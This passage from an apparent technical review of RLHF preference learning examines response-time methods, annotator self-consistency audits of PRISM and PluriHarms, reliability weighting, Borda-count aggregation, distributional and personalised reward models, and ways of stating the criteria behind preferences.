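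| Reading length | ResponseRank compares answers of similar length | A short but difficult text can still take a long time |
| Differences between people | ResponseRank ranks each annotator separately, and Li, Zhang and colleagues fit each person separately | Sawarni and colleagues assume one shared reward function and barrier |
| Non-decision time | The diffusion methods subtract it, and a constant delay does not affect ResponseRank's order | The delay may vary with the text |
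| Distraction | Rankings, and a cap on long times in Sawarni and colleagues, limit the effect of one long pause | A pause for coffee still looks like hesitation |
| Fatigue | ResponseRank can group by session | Speed and caution may change within a session |

When people respond at different speeds, using response times can make predictions less accurate than ignoring them. In the ResponseRank simulations, a method that predicted the times directly did well when every group worked at the same speed, but when speeds differed, its accuracy fell to 64.8% in a setting where the Bradley–Terry model reached 76.9%. Li, Zhang and colleagues also warn of bias against people who respond slowly, and advise businesses to get consent before recording response times.

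Non-decision time is the time someone needs to take in the options before weighing them. It averaged roughly 0.4 to 0.7 seconds in the three food and snack datasets. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that leaving it in the response times hardly affected their algorithm's ability to find the best option. This makes sense, because a constant delay compresses differences in strength without reversing their order. With a = 1 and a delay of 0.4, the ratios for v = 2 and v = 3 become 1.09 and 1.36, so the second preference looks 24% stronger instead of 50%. The error therefore matters more when preference strength is used to weigh risks than when the goal is only to find the best option.

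Sawarni and colleagues argue that a small mistake about this delay has only a second-order effect on their estimates, but their formula doesn't seem to support this. The correction can fix errors in predicting the response time, but an unsubtracted delay enters both the recorded times and the model that learns to predict them, so it cancels out of the correction and stays in the divisor. If the true gap is 2, a leftover delay of 0.1 gives an estimate of 0.964/0.582, or 1.66, however accurate r₀ is.

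Fatigue could make an annotator's preferences look weaker than they are, if the annotator slows down, or stronger, if they become less careful and answer faster. Suppose v stays at 1 while the barrier a falls from 1 to 0.5 over a long session. The ratio v/a then doubles, and a diffusion method that assumes constant caution would overestimate the strength of the later preferences by a factor of two. ResponseRank would also overestimate it if it ranked the hurried answers together with the earlier ones. Dividing the session into shorter blocks would help, but the MultiPref test grouped comparisons only by annotator and text length.

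Even a perfectly measured response time shows only how strongly someone prefers an option given what they believe. A shopper who believes a chatbot's false claim that the cheapest television has 8K resolution may choose it quickly. A reward model trained on response times would treat that quick choice as a strong preference, so it might reward the false claim more than a model trained on the choice alone would.

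## Audits of recorded feedback: the same person judging twice

All the methods so far try to measure a preference more accurately, by asking better questions, showing people the outcome or timing their answers, and they assume that the preference exists. Suppose someone rates a chatbot's reply 80 out of 100 and later rates the same reply 30. They may have changed their mind or misread the reply, or they may have had no view about it either time. To find out, researchers need at least two judgements of the same thing by the same person, which few feedback datasets contain.

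### Answers without a settled preference

Survey researchers encountered this problem long before anyone trained a chatbot. Converse (1964) found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated on several issues. Many people seemed to have no opinion and to have answered because they were asked. Such answers are called non-attitudes. Krosnick (1999) reported that adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can change its results dramatically.

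Other answers do reflect something the person cares about but depend on the form of the question. Slovic (1995) argued that people often have no complete ranking of their options and instead construct a preference when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) demonstrated this with gambles. Participants chose between two bets and, separately, put a price on each. One bet offered a good chance of a small prize and the other a small chance of a large prize. An illustrative pair is a 90% chance of $10 and a 10% chance of $90, both worth $9 on average. People often chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. A common explanation is that people pay more attention to the odds when choosing and to the size of the prize when naming a price. For someone who reversed their preference this way, a system that learned from their choices would recommend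 a different bet than a system that learned from their prices.

Some chatbot projects collect feedback by asking people to choose between two replies, and others ask people to score replies. Developers can turn scores into choices by treating the higher-scored reply as the preferred one, but this works only if people would have chosen the reply they scored higher.

### Searching two datasets for contradictions

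In the position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in two public datasets. In the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked to 21 language models and rated the replies with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it. In the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people in the United States rated how harmful it would be for an AI assistant to help with each of 150 requests, on a scale from 0 to 100.

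Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to score how close two prompts were in meaning, with 1 for identical text. They collected pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, requiring a similarity of 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms. They counted a conflict when the two ratings differed by 15 points or more, and found conflicts in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

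Neither figure measures only self-contradiction. Nearly all the PRISM conflicts involved identical prompts, but only 65 of the 136 also involved identical replies. In PRISM, a person's opening prompt goes to up to four models and the person rates every reply, so people are supposed to give different scores to different replies. According to *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026), PRISM participants gave the replies they chose an average score of 81.7 and the other replies 54.1.

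The audit's robustness check suggests the same problem. It lists 43,933 pairs at the same threshold of 0.9, far more than 683, and 55% of them conflict. Less similar pairs, between 0.6 and 0.9, conflict slightly less often, at 52%. If people were failing to treat similar prompts alike, closer prompts should produce fewer conflicts. This pattern makes more sense if most of the pairs are different answers to one prompt. The paper also says that the typical PRISM participant gave conflicting scores on more than half of their similar pairs, a figure that seems to come from the larger pool.

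The 673 observations in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each request, from harmless to clearly harmful, so two similar prompts can differ in how harmful they are. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of the seven pairs deserved different ratings. By the definitions in their appendix, someone correctly rated the worse request as more harmful in about 106 of the 240 conflicts.

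### Identical replies with different scores

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the PRISM conflicts in which the prompt, the reply and the model were all the same. This left 44 cases, with an average difference of 35 points. They sorted these cases by likely cause.

| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
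| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeats the prompt | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 |

The neutral answer about Kanye West could seem balanced or evasive, and the person may have seen it differently each time. With the repeated prompt, the 47 suggests the person didn't read the reply.

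The researchers classified each case by the type of content, the quality of the reply, the pattern of scores, and whether reasonable standards of judgement could conflict. They also considered whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about such content, and this nearly determines the classification. They classified all 18 conflicts over greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes largely because they couldn't think of a plausible preference about it, yet they treat the result as evidence that their categories are meaningful. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores.

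The sample also can't show how common non-attitudes are, because it contains only conflicts and the paper doesn't report how many identical replies received similar scores. Only four of the 44 cases involved ethical or political values, although judgements about such values are the paper's main concern.

It is also unclear whether most of these people were judging on separate occasions, as the paper assumes. After the opening turn, PRISM shows two replies from the same model. Kirk and colleagues report that these are more alike in style and content than the opening replies, which come from different models, and a model replying twice to "thank you" may well produce the same words. If the people in the audit were rating two identical texts at once, their scores are little evidence of whether preferences last. Some may have moved one slider higher only because they had to pick a reply to continue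 with. The "Hello" case is stronger. PRISM never shows three replies from one model together, so at least two of those ratings came from different moments.

### The same request in different words

The clearest evidence comes from the three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues judged to be the same request in different words. Of the 281 pairs of ratings, 16.7% differed by more than 30 points.

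| Subject of the two requests | Average ratings | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Bypassing a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Large changes in a person's rating were about as common for the app as for the reactor. One person rated the two reactor requests 100 and 0. The app ratings moved in both directions, so their averages almost matched, but the second wording of the reactor request lowered its average by 15 points.

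The reactor request with the higher rating mentioned overriding controls and ignoring alarms. The other mentioned maximising power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign of constructed preferences, but missing knowledge could also explain it. Someone who knows little about reactors may think maximising power is an ordinary engineering goal. Their wish to avoid a nuclear accident could be stable, and they would then need an explanation of what the request could lead to.

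Carelessness probably doesn't explain all the swings. Li and colleagues excluded eight people who failed attention checks, and the remaining 100 gave a set of clearly harmful requests an average of 92 and a set of harmless ones an average of 7. But the evidence is thin, because it covers three pairs of prompts and a single researcher judged the prompts in each pair equivalent. In a follow-up survey of 15 people, the wording had a significant effect on one of two pairs.

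### Which errors more data can remove

The app and reactor pairs illustrate the difference between random and systematic error. Suppose each person's rating of a request is off by about 20 points at random, and a particular wording also lowers everyone's rating by 15 points. The table shows how far the average rating would typically be from the average that a very large group would give without the wording effect.

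| Number of people | Random error only | Random error and wording effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 10 | 18 |
| 100 | 2 | 15.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 15.0 |

The random part of the error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, while the wording effect stays at 15 points.

More data can entrench a mistake when many labellers have no preference. Suppose 20% of labellers prefer the shorter of two answers. The other 80% have no preference but pick the long answer 65% of the time because it looks more thorough. The short answer then wins 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.35 = 48% of comparisons. With 100 comparisons, either answer could come out ahead by chance. With 10,000, the long answer will almost certainly come out ahead, and a reward model will learn to score it higher even though everyone with a preference wants the short one. If the 80% had picked at random, the short answer would have won 60%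 of the time and more data would have helped.

### Whether a better noise model is enough

Ghafouri and colleagues discuss the objection that existing statistical tools can already account for these errors. A developer can give each annotator their own reliability in the Bradley–Terry model and add terms for individual items. Some inconsistency is also harmless. The paper accepts that if someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, they have a weak preference for A, and training on that preference can be reasonable.

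They reply that different kinds of answer need different treatment. A non-attitude contains no information about what the person values, whereas a constructed preference is informative as long as the wording stays the same. Putting both on one scale of noisiness hides this difference. They also argue that inconsistency leans towards permissive judgements of harm, which standard noise models handle poorly.

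The evidence for a permissive lean is weaker than it looks because it comes from an "inconsistency ratio" rather than from people rating the same request twice. The ratio is the variance of a person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy, divided by the variance of their ratings across random sets of requests. Suppose Ana and Ben both have a variance of 450 across random sets. On five privacy requests of increasing severity, Ana gives ratings of 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80, while Ben gives 80, 83, 85, 87 and 90. By the paper's interpretation, Ana's ratio of 1 is no better than random, and Ben's ratio of 0.03 is very consistent.

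But Ana may be distinguishing mild requests from severe ones, and PluriHarms includes both by design. Anyone who rates everything in a theme as very harmful will tend to have a high average and a low ratio. The paper's correlation of −0.65 between the ratio and average harm ratings could therefore arise, at least in part, even if every rater were perfectly reliable.

The paper's most striking results use the same ratio. People with below-median ratios rated requests 13.2 points more harmful than the others did. Each group is half of the participants, so removing one would move the overall average by about 6.6 points, but the abstract presents the full 13.2-point gap as the shift that filtering causes.

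The paper also reports that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority label, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers repeatedly drew five people for each of 150 prompts and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 labels (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The reported figure probably combines the two, which total 28 labels (18.7%), but only the 17 changes came from filtering out the less consistent half. Li and colleagues also deliberately favoured borderline prompts, whose labels flip more easily than most.

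The reactor pair gives a better reason to doubt that a noise model is enough. A model can include a term for the effect of wording, but it can estimate that term only if people have judged the same request in more than one wording. If everyone sees one version, the data contain only the sum of the request's perceived harm and the wording effect, and any split between the two fits equally well. Collecting ratings of both versions shows how large the effect is, but not whether 80 or 65 is closer to what people would think after learning how reactors work.

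### Repeated questions and the option to abstain

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between the two showings. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. None of the demographic or psychological traits in the audit predicted the inconsistency ratio well, so developers can't avoid this cost by screening annotators in advance.

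In the example of the short and long answers, repetition would help distinguish labellers who have no view from those who care. Labellers who have no view and pick the long answer 65% of the time would agree with themselves on only about 55% of repeats, while those who care would always agree. But repetition would not catch a labeller who always picks the longer answer, or one who consistently takes "helpful" to mean comforting when the developer means informative, because both would agree with themselves every time. The recommended 15 to 20 repeats also give only a rough estimate of each person's reliability. Someone whose long-run rate of agreement is 80% could easily score from 60% to 95% on 20 repeats.

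Asking the question again in different words can expose a wording effect that exact repetition would miss. It also takes more skill, because someone has to write two versions that differ in wording but not in substance. Whether two versions meet that standard can be debatable, as it is for the reactor prompts.

Another remedy is to let people say they have no preference. If everyone without a view did so in the example, the short answer would win all the remaining comparisons. Even if only half did, it would win 57%.

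Real annotators may not use such an option often enough. MultiPref, the dataset of chatbot comparisons used in the ResponseRank study, asked people how confident they were in each judgement. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) reports that they chose "absolutely confident" 69% of the time, and "not confident" or "random guess" for only 4% of nearly 42,000 judgements. Some may really have been sure, but people can also feel sure of a preference they constructed on the spot.

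### Weighting annotators by reliability

Huang and colleagues propose reliability-guided preference optimisation (RGPO), which uses several people's judgements of each pair and doesn't require anyone to judge the same pair twice. It assumes that every pair has a latent true preference, which may be for A, for B or a tie. It estimates how often each annotator gives each answer for each possible true preference. It then uses these rates to work out the most likely true preference for every pair, updates the rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

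Suppose two annotators disagree about whether A or B is better, ties are impossible, and A and B were equally likely to be better before anyone judged them. If one annotator is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, the odds that the more reliable one is right are 0.9 × 0.4 to 0.1 × 0.6, or 6 to 1. The method would give that person's answer an 86% probability of being correct, whereas a simple vote would be tied.

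RGPO drops the pairs it considers ties and gives each remaining pair a weight in training:

weight = ½ × (1 + tanh(1 − H))

H measures disagreement among the annotators who picked a side, with more reliable people counting for more. It is 0 if they all agree and 1 if they are evenly split. With four equally reliable annotators, a pair has a weight of 0.88 if the vote is unanimous, 0.59 if it is 3–1 and 0.50 if it is 2–2. An evenly split pair therefore has more than half the influence of a unanimous one.

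RGPO treats agreement with other people as reliability, which is different from being consistent with one's own judgments. If most annotators favour long answers for no good reason, RGPO will rate them as reliable and mark down a careful person who consistently prefers short ones. It can also treat an unusual but genuine preference as an error. Because it assumes that annotators have a true preference for every pair, it has no separate category for a non-attitude and can at best represent one as a tie.

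Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on MultiPref and on HelpSteer2, another dataset with several judgements of each pair. They trained two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with direct preference optimisation and two related algorithms. The table shows win rates, corrected for answer length, for direct preference optimisation on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's.

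| Training data and model | Before this training | Ordinary training | Training with RGPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiPref, Llama | 30.3% | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| MultiPref, Qwen | 49.1% | 50.8% | 52.0% |
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 30.3% | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| HelpSteer2, Qwen | 49.1% | 44.3% | 46.4% |

RGPO raised this win rate in all 12 comparisons across the three algorithms, significantly in eight. On Arena-Hard, which uses harder prompts, it raised the score in ten of 12 comparisons, but only four gains were significant. On HelpSteer2, much of the benefit came from limiting the damage done by ordinary training. Qwen still did worse on AlpacaEval 2 after RGPO than before any of this training.

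Inferring better labels and dropping ties improved results much more than giving contested pairs less weight did. The full method gave Llama a win rate of 38.3% on MultiPref, and removing the weights lowered it only to 37.5%. Keeping the weights but using ordinary vote-based labels gave 35.8%, almost the same as ordinary training.

The improvement may have come mostly from training on fewer doubtful pairs, rather than from knowing which annotators are reliable, since RGPO classified 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under simple voting. Huang and colleagues also tested removing the judgements that annotators had marked as unsure, which gave a win rate of 36.1%, but this removed only 4% of judgements. They didn't test dropping the pairs with the closest votes, in the same number as RGPO dropped.

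HelpSteer2 adds to this doubt because it doesn't record who made each judgement. Huang and colleagues treated everyone listed first for a pair as one annotator, everyone listed second as another, and so on. They found systematic scoring differences between these positions and argue that the positions still contain useful information. But a position's score doesn't measure any one person's reliability, so the gains on HelpSteer2 may come mainly from discarding contested pairs.

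Ghafouri and colleagues left open whether filtering or weighting by their diagnostics would improve reward models. RGPO's results make it plausible that cleaning up contested labels helps, but they don't answer that question, because Huang and colleagues trained chatbots without a separate reward model and had no record of anyone contradicting themselves. Automated benchmarks also can't show whether the chatbots served the annotators' preferences better.

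A direct test would have people judge some pairs twice, with some repeats worded identically and others reworded. Researchers could then train one reward model on all the judgements, another without those from people who often contradicted themselves, and a third after removing the same number of judgements at random. They could compare how well the three models predict new choices, ideally ones people make after seeing how the answers turned out. These choices should come from everyone, including those who often contradicted themselves, because a model tested only on consistent people could look better just because their choices are easier to predict.

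## Analyses of pooled feedback: people who want different things

Even if every labeller had settled preferences and judged consistently, their pooled judgements could contradict one another because different people want different things. A reward model trained on the pool still has to give each response a single score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what that score represents.

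They attribute such contradictions to hidden context, which they say also includes facts that only the labeller could see and lapses of attention. In their example, a chatbot advises American high-school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so their feedback trains the chatbot to mention it less. Most conversations improve slightly, but poorer students lose information they need to work out how to afford college. The reward model can't learn that the advice suits some students and not others, because nobody recorded family income.

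### How a reward model combines conflicting choices

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to unlimited pooled comparisons ranks options by their Borda count, the average chance of beating another option. Apart from a small adjustment that keeps the rewards finite, the best fit predicts the number of wins each option actually had. Because the model predicts more wins for options with higher rewards, an option that won more often must have a higher reward. The proof assumes that people compare every pair equally often and that the model can give any option any reward, so it describes real reward models only approximately.

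A ranking by wins can differ greatly from a ranking by average benefit. Suppose 60% of people value A at 1 and B at 0, while 40% value A at 0 and B at 10. If everyone always picks the option they value more, A wins 60% of the time and its fitted reward is higher by ln(60/40), or 0.41, so a chatbot trained on these choices will favour A. But the average value of A is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, while B's is 0.4 × 10 = 4.0.

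The choices would look the same if the second group valued B at only 0.1, which would make B's average value 0.04. No method could tell these two populations apart from such comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that for any learning algorithm, there is some population whose average values it will rank wrongly, even with unlimited comparisons.

Inconsistent choices would provide some of the missing information. If everyone in the example chose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, the larger group would pick A only 73% of the time, because its members care little, and the smaller group would almost always pick B. A would then win only 44% of comparisons. As with one person's choices, however, this signal fades once preferences are strong.

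The two rankings agree when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, because the fitted rewards then put the options in order of average value. The rankings can differ when disagreement is concentrated on particular options, as with the Pell Grant.

The Borda count also depends on which other options people compared. Suppose 60% of people rank three options A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its average is 70%. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although most people prefer A to B. If C were removed from the data, the model would rank A first.

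Labellers can exploit this. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive to misreport, which social choice theorists have long known about. A lone crowdworker has little chance of changing the result this way, since they rarely know which comparisons other people will make, but an organised group might.

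Average value is still not obviously the correct target. Calculating it requires putting different people's feelings on a common scale, so that one person's 10 is ten times another's 1. Response times may show how strongly one person prefers an option, but they don't provide that common scale. Averages also give great influence to people with extreme preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such people could be dangerous. The Borda count limits that influence, but developers may mistake the fitted reward for a measure of average benefit.

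### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which predicts a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide distribution is a sign that hidden context affects how people judge that answer.

In the mean-and-variance version, each answer has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The model treats a comparison as one random draw from each distribution, and the higher draw wins:

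P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's mean is higher by 1, A wins 76% of the time when both standard deviations are 1, and 59% of the time when both are 3. A single pair can't show whether a 59% win rate comes from wide distributions or a small gap, so the method relies on how each answer does against many others. The categorical version predicts a probability for each of a fixed set of evenly spaced scores, so it can represent two groups with opposing preferences, which a normal distribution would merge into a single wide peak.

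A developer can use the distributions to find contested answers and read them. The distributions can also be used for risk-averse training, which scores each answer by a low point in its distribution, such as the 1st percentile. In the mean-and-variance version, this is μ − 2.33σ. An answer with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 2 then scores −3.2, while one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores −0.2.

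Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. Labellers had picked the more helpful and honest answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. Pooling the halves hides which instruction applied to each comparison. The researchers gave the reward models prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training, each with a safe and a harmful answer, and counted how often a model scored the harmful answer higher. They also measured how often each model agreed with people's choices of the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts.

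| Reward model | Training labels | Scored the harmful answer higher | Agreed on helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

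Predicting distributions did not help by itself, since both new versions did worse than the standard model on the harmful answers until the researchers added risk aversion. The risk-averse categorical model then almost halved the standard model's rate, but its agreement on helpfulness was two percentage points lower. The researchers only had the models score answers written in advance and didn't train a chatbot on these rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how one would behave.

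The method also detected that something was missing from the pooled data. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that the answers explain. In the mean-and-variance version, it was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two together. In the categorical version, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because 0.53 came from the pooled labels in one version and from the harmlessness labels alone in the other, a developer can compare datasets within a version but can't read much into a single figure.

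Risk aversion suits a conflict between helpfulness and harm, where the cautious choice is usually right, but it suits the Pell Grant case much less well. In the example with A and B, B has a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 4.9, so the mean-and-variance version would score it at −7.4 even with perfect estimates of both. A would score −0.5 and win, although nobody values B below 0, because the rule counts a minority's strong enthusiasm for B as a risk.

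### Inferring whose preference it is

If the labellers are users who want different answers, a developer can try to score answers differently for each of them. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to do this with two linked networks. An encoder reads a few of a person's choices and summarises them as a list of numbers, z, with some uncertainty about each. A reward model then scores an answer using both the answer and z. Training favours values of z that help predict the person's other choices, and penalises them for differing from a shared starting distribution. The only extra information the method needs is which choices came from the same person.

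High overall accuracy can hide poor accuracy on the choices people disagree about. In one test, two simulated users agreed on the best and worst of four kinds of pet but disagreed about the middle two. A standard reward model correctly predicted 95% of all their choices but only 63% of the disputed ones. Variational preference learning predicted every choice correctly.

Giving people separate rewards brings back the problem of scale, because the fitted rewards can be much larger for one person than for another. Poddar and colleagues therefore replaced each reward with the chance that the person would prefer that option to others in the data. This put everyone on a scale from 0 to 1 and made training more effective, but it discards any difference in how much people care. In simulated tasks, robots trained on the personalised rewards reached their user's goal far more often than robots trained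 on pooled rewards. Choosing the most informative questions halved the number of questions needed.

Other methods describe each person as a mixture of a few shared tastes. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) learn several basic reward functions from everyone's choices, then give each person a set of weights that add up to 1. Suppose one basic function rewards brevity and another rewards warmth, and answer A scores 2 higher than B on brevity but 1 lower on warmth. For someone with weights of 0.8 on brevity and 0.2 on warmth, the reward gap is 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4, so they should pick A 80% of the time. For someone with the opposite weights, the gap is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, so they should pick A 40% of the time. The method has to learn only the weights for a new user, so a handful of choices may be enough.

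The table shows how accurately these methods predicted choices that they had not been trained on. All the LoRe results are for new users.

| Method and users | Choices from each person | Standard model | Personalised model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variational preference learning, two simulated users | 2–8 | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| Variational preference learning, four simulated users | 2–8 | 53.5% | 61.5% |
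| LoRe, 1,000 simulated users with very diverse tastes | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| LoRe, 20 people who compared summaries of Reddit posts | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| LoRe, 643 people from PRISM | About 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The standard model scores about 50% in the first row because Poddar and colleagues removed from the test the pairs on which the simulated users agreed. The Reddit result depends on how well the standard model has been trained. For that result, the shared part of the model was trained on 100 choices from each of 20 other people. With 150 choices each, the standard model improved to 64.3% and LoRe only to 66.7%, so LoRe's gain fell from 6.2 points to 2.4.

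The PRISM result is the most impressive and the hardest to explain. Four choices per person gave a larger gain than 50 did on Reddit, perhaps because PRISM participants discussed contentious subjects, on which tastes differ more. A good check would be to predict each person's choices with someone else's weights. If accuracy stayed near 71%, individual taste would explain little of the gain.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) provides some independent support for a large gain. It uses a similar mixture of shared rewards and reports a 10–15% improvement over standard training in AUROC, the ranking measure from the GATE experiment. The method needed fewer than ten answers per user. Training a separate model for each user did poorly, because no single person supplied enough data.

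Variational preference learning did much worse with real crowds. In LoRe's tests it predicted 58.2% of new PRISM users' choices, below the standard model's 61.0%. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, attribute this kind of failure to sparse feedback, which can make the encoder produce nearly the same z for everyone. Their own method combines LoRe's shared tastes with an estimate of uncertainty. It gives more influence to a person's clearer choices and makes milder predictions when the relevant tastes conflict:

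P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m / √(1 + πs²/8)))

Here m is the weighted average of the reward gaps under the different tastes, and s² is their variance. Suppose someone has equal weights on two tastes, and the reward gap is 4 in A's favor under one and 0 under the other. Then m = 2 and s² = 4, and the formula gives 78%, whereas the ordinary formula would give 88%. Lee and colleagues report that their method beat LoRe and the other alternatives on three benchmarks, including PRISM.

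A model that can predict someone's choices between existing answers may still not write answers they prefer. Bose and colleagues explain that researchers working with old datasets can't ask the original labellers about new answers, so they rely on automated judges, which tend to reflect majority taste. Kirk and colleagues did go back to PRISM participants, who only slightly preferred the personally trained chatbot.

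### Putting the criterion into words

A set of weights doesn't show what people were responding to, so other researchers try to describe the criterion in plain language. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts with recorded choices and searches for a short list of principles that would reproduce them. A language model generates rules that could explain each choice, such as preferring the more polite answer. The method groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. It then tests how often each remaining rule predicts the answer people chose, and keeps the best ones.

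Findeis and colleagues tested each list of rules by giving it to a language model and having the model predict choices that had not been used to write the list. GPT-4o already agreed with most ordinary human choices, so the list did not improve its predictions of them. When the researchers reversed every label, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without a list and 66% with one. The method can therefore discover a criterion that differs from the model's own, but predictions made with the list were still wrong for about a third of the reversed choices.

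Findeis and colleagues also wrote lists for two individuals, from 9 and 12 choices, and for two groups of PRISM participants. One group seemed to want conciseness and the other more detailed descriptions. Each list fitted its own person or group better than the other one, but they tested the lists on the same choices they had used to write them. With so few choices, many different lists could fit. They stress that a list can match people's choices without being the reason for them.

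In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) derive features from the answers themselves instead of starting with a language model's guesses. They convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtract one answer's numbers from the other's, and train a small network to express the difference using about four of 32 features. A language model then reads examples of each feature and names it. Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, after allowing for length.

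These few features captured about two thirds of the predictive power of a full reward model. Some labellers had also written explanations, which the method had not used. In 60% of cases, the explanation matched at least one active feature in that pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

The method revealed sharp conflicts between datasets that developers often mix. On LMArena, a site where visitors compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. Jokes improved an answer's chances on Reddit and LMArena but reduced them in HH-RLHF.

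However, a feature's name can be misleading. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points, although 75% of the labellers placed themselves in the centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. A reward model trained on these choices might still learn to penalise sustainability where it is relevant.

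Only the second of these two methods led to a retrained model. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and its other scores did not change noticeably. This shows that the feature had identified the labels responsible for the problem. But reversing them overruled the labellers' choices, so the result is evidence of better control over the objective rather than a more accurate picture of what the labellers wanted.

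Written criteria can also help before labelling begins. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had the same labellers work under three conditions and trained a reward model on each set of labels. The starting model averaged 71.0 on a group of benchmarks.

| What labellers received | Score after training | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
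| Also a written description of what a good answer needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also the full procedure, with search engines and other tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

A language model wrote the descriptions, which covered the type of task, how subjective and controversial it was, the qualities the user probably wanted, and a guideline for judging that pair. The descriptions added 0.7 points, but their effect alone is uncertain because each condition used different pairs, and reward models trained on the three sets beforehand had differed by up to 0.6 points. The full procedure made a much clearer difference, partly because labellers could check facts and run code, which supplies missing information more than it corrects a misunderstood criterion.

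Liu and colleagues also trained chatbots with their finished reward models. A version of Llama-3.1-8B averaged 40.9 on four automated tests, compared with 34.4 with the best of their earlier reward models. Theirs is the only one of the three projects that used its improved labels, through a reward model, to train a chatbot. The gain came from the whole process, including 26 million selected comparisons, so it can't be credited to the written descriptions.

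### Different values and different readings of "helpful"

Two labellers can disagree even if they want the same thing. Suppose a user asks for an angry resignation letter. Both answers provide one, but the second also suggests waiting a day before sending it. Maya picks the first because she takes "helpful" to mean doing what the user asked. Tom picks the second because he takes "helpful" to mean leaving the user better off. Both might welcome the suggestion if they were resigning themselves.

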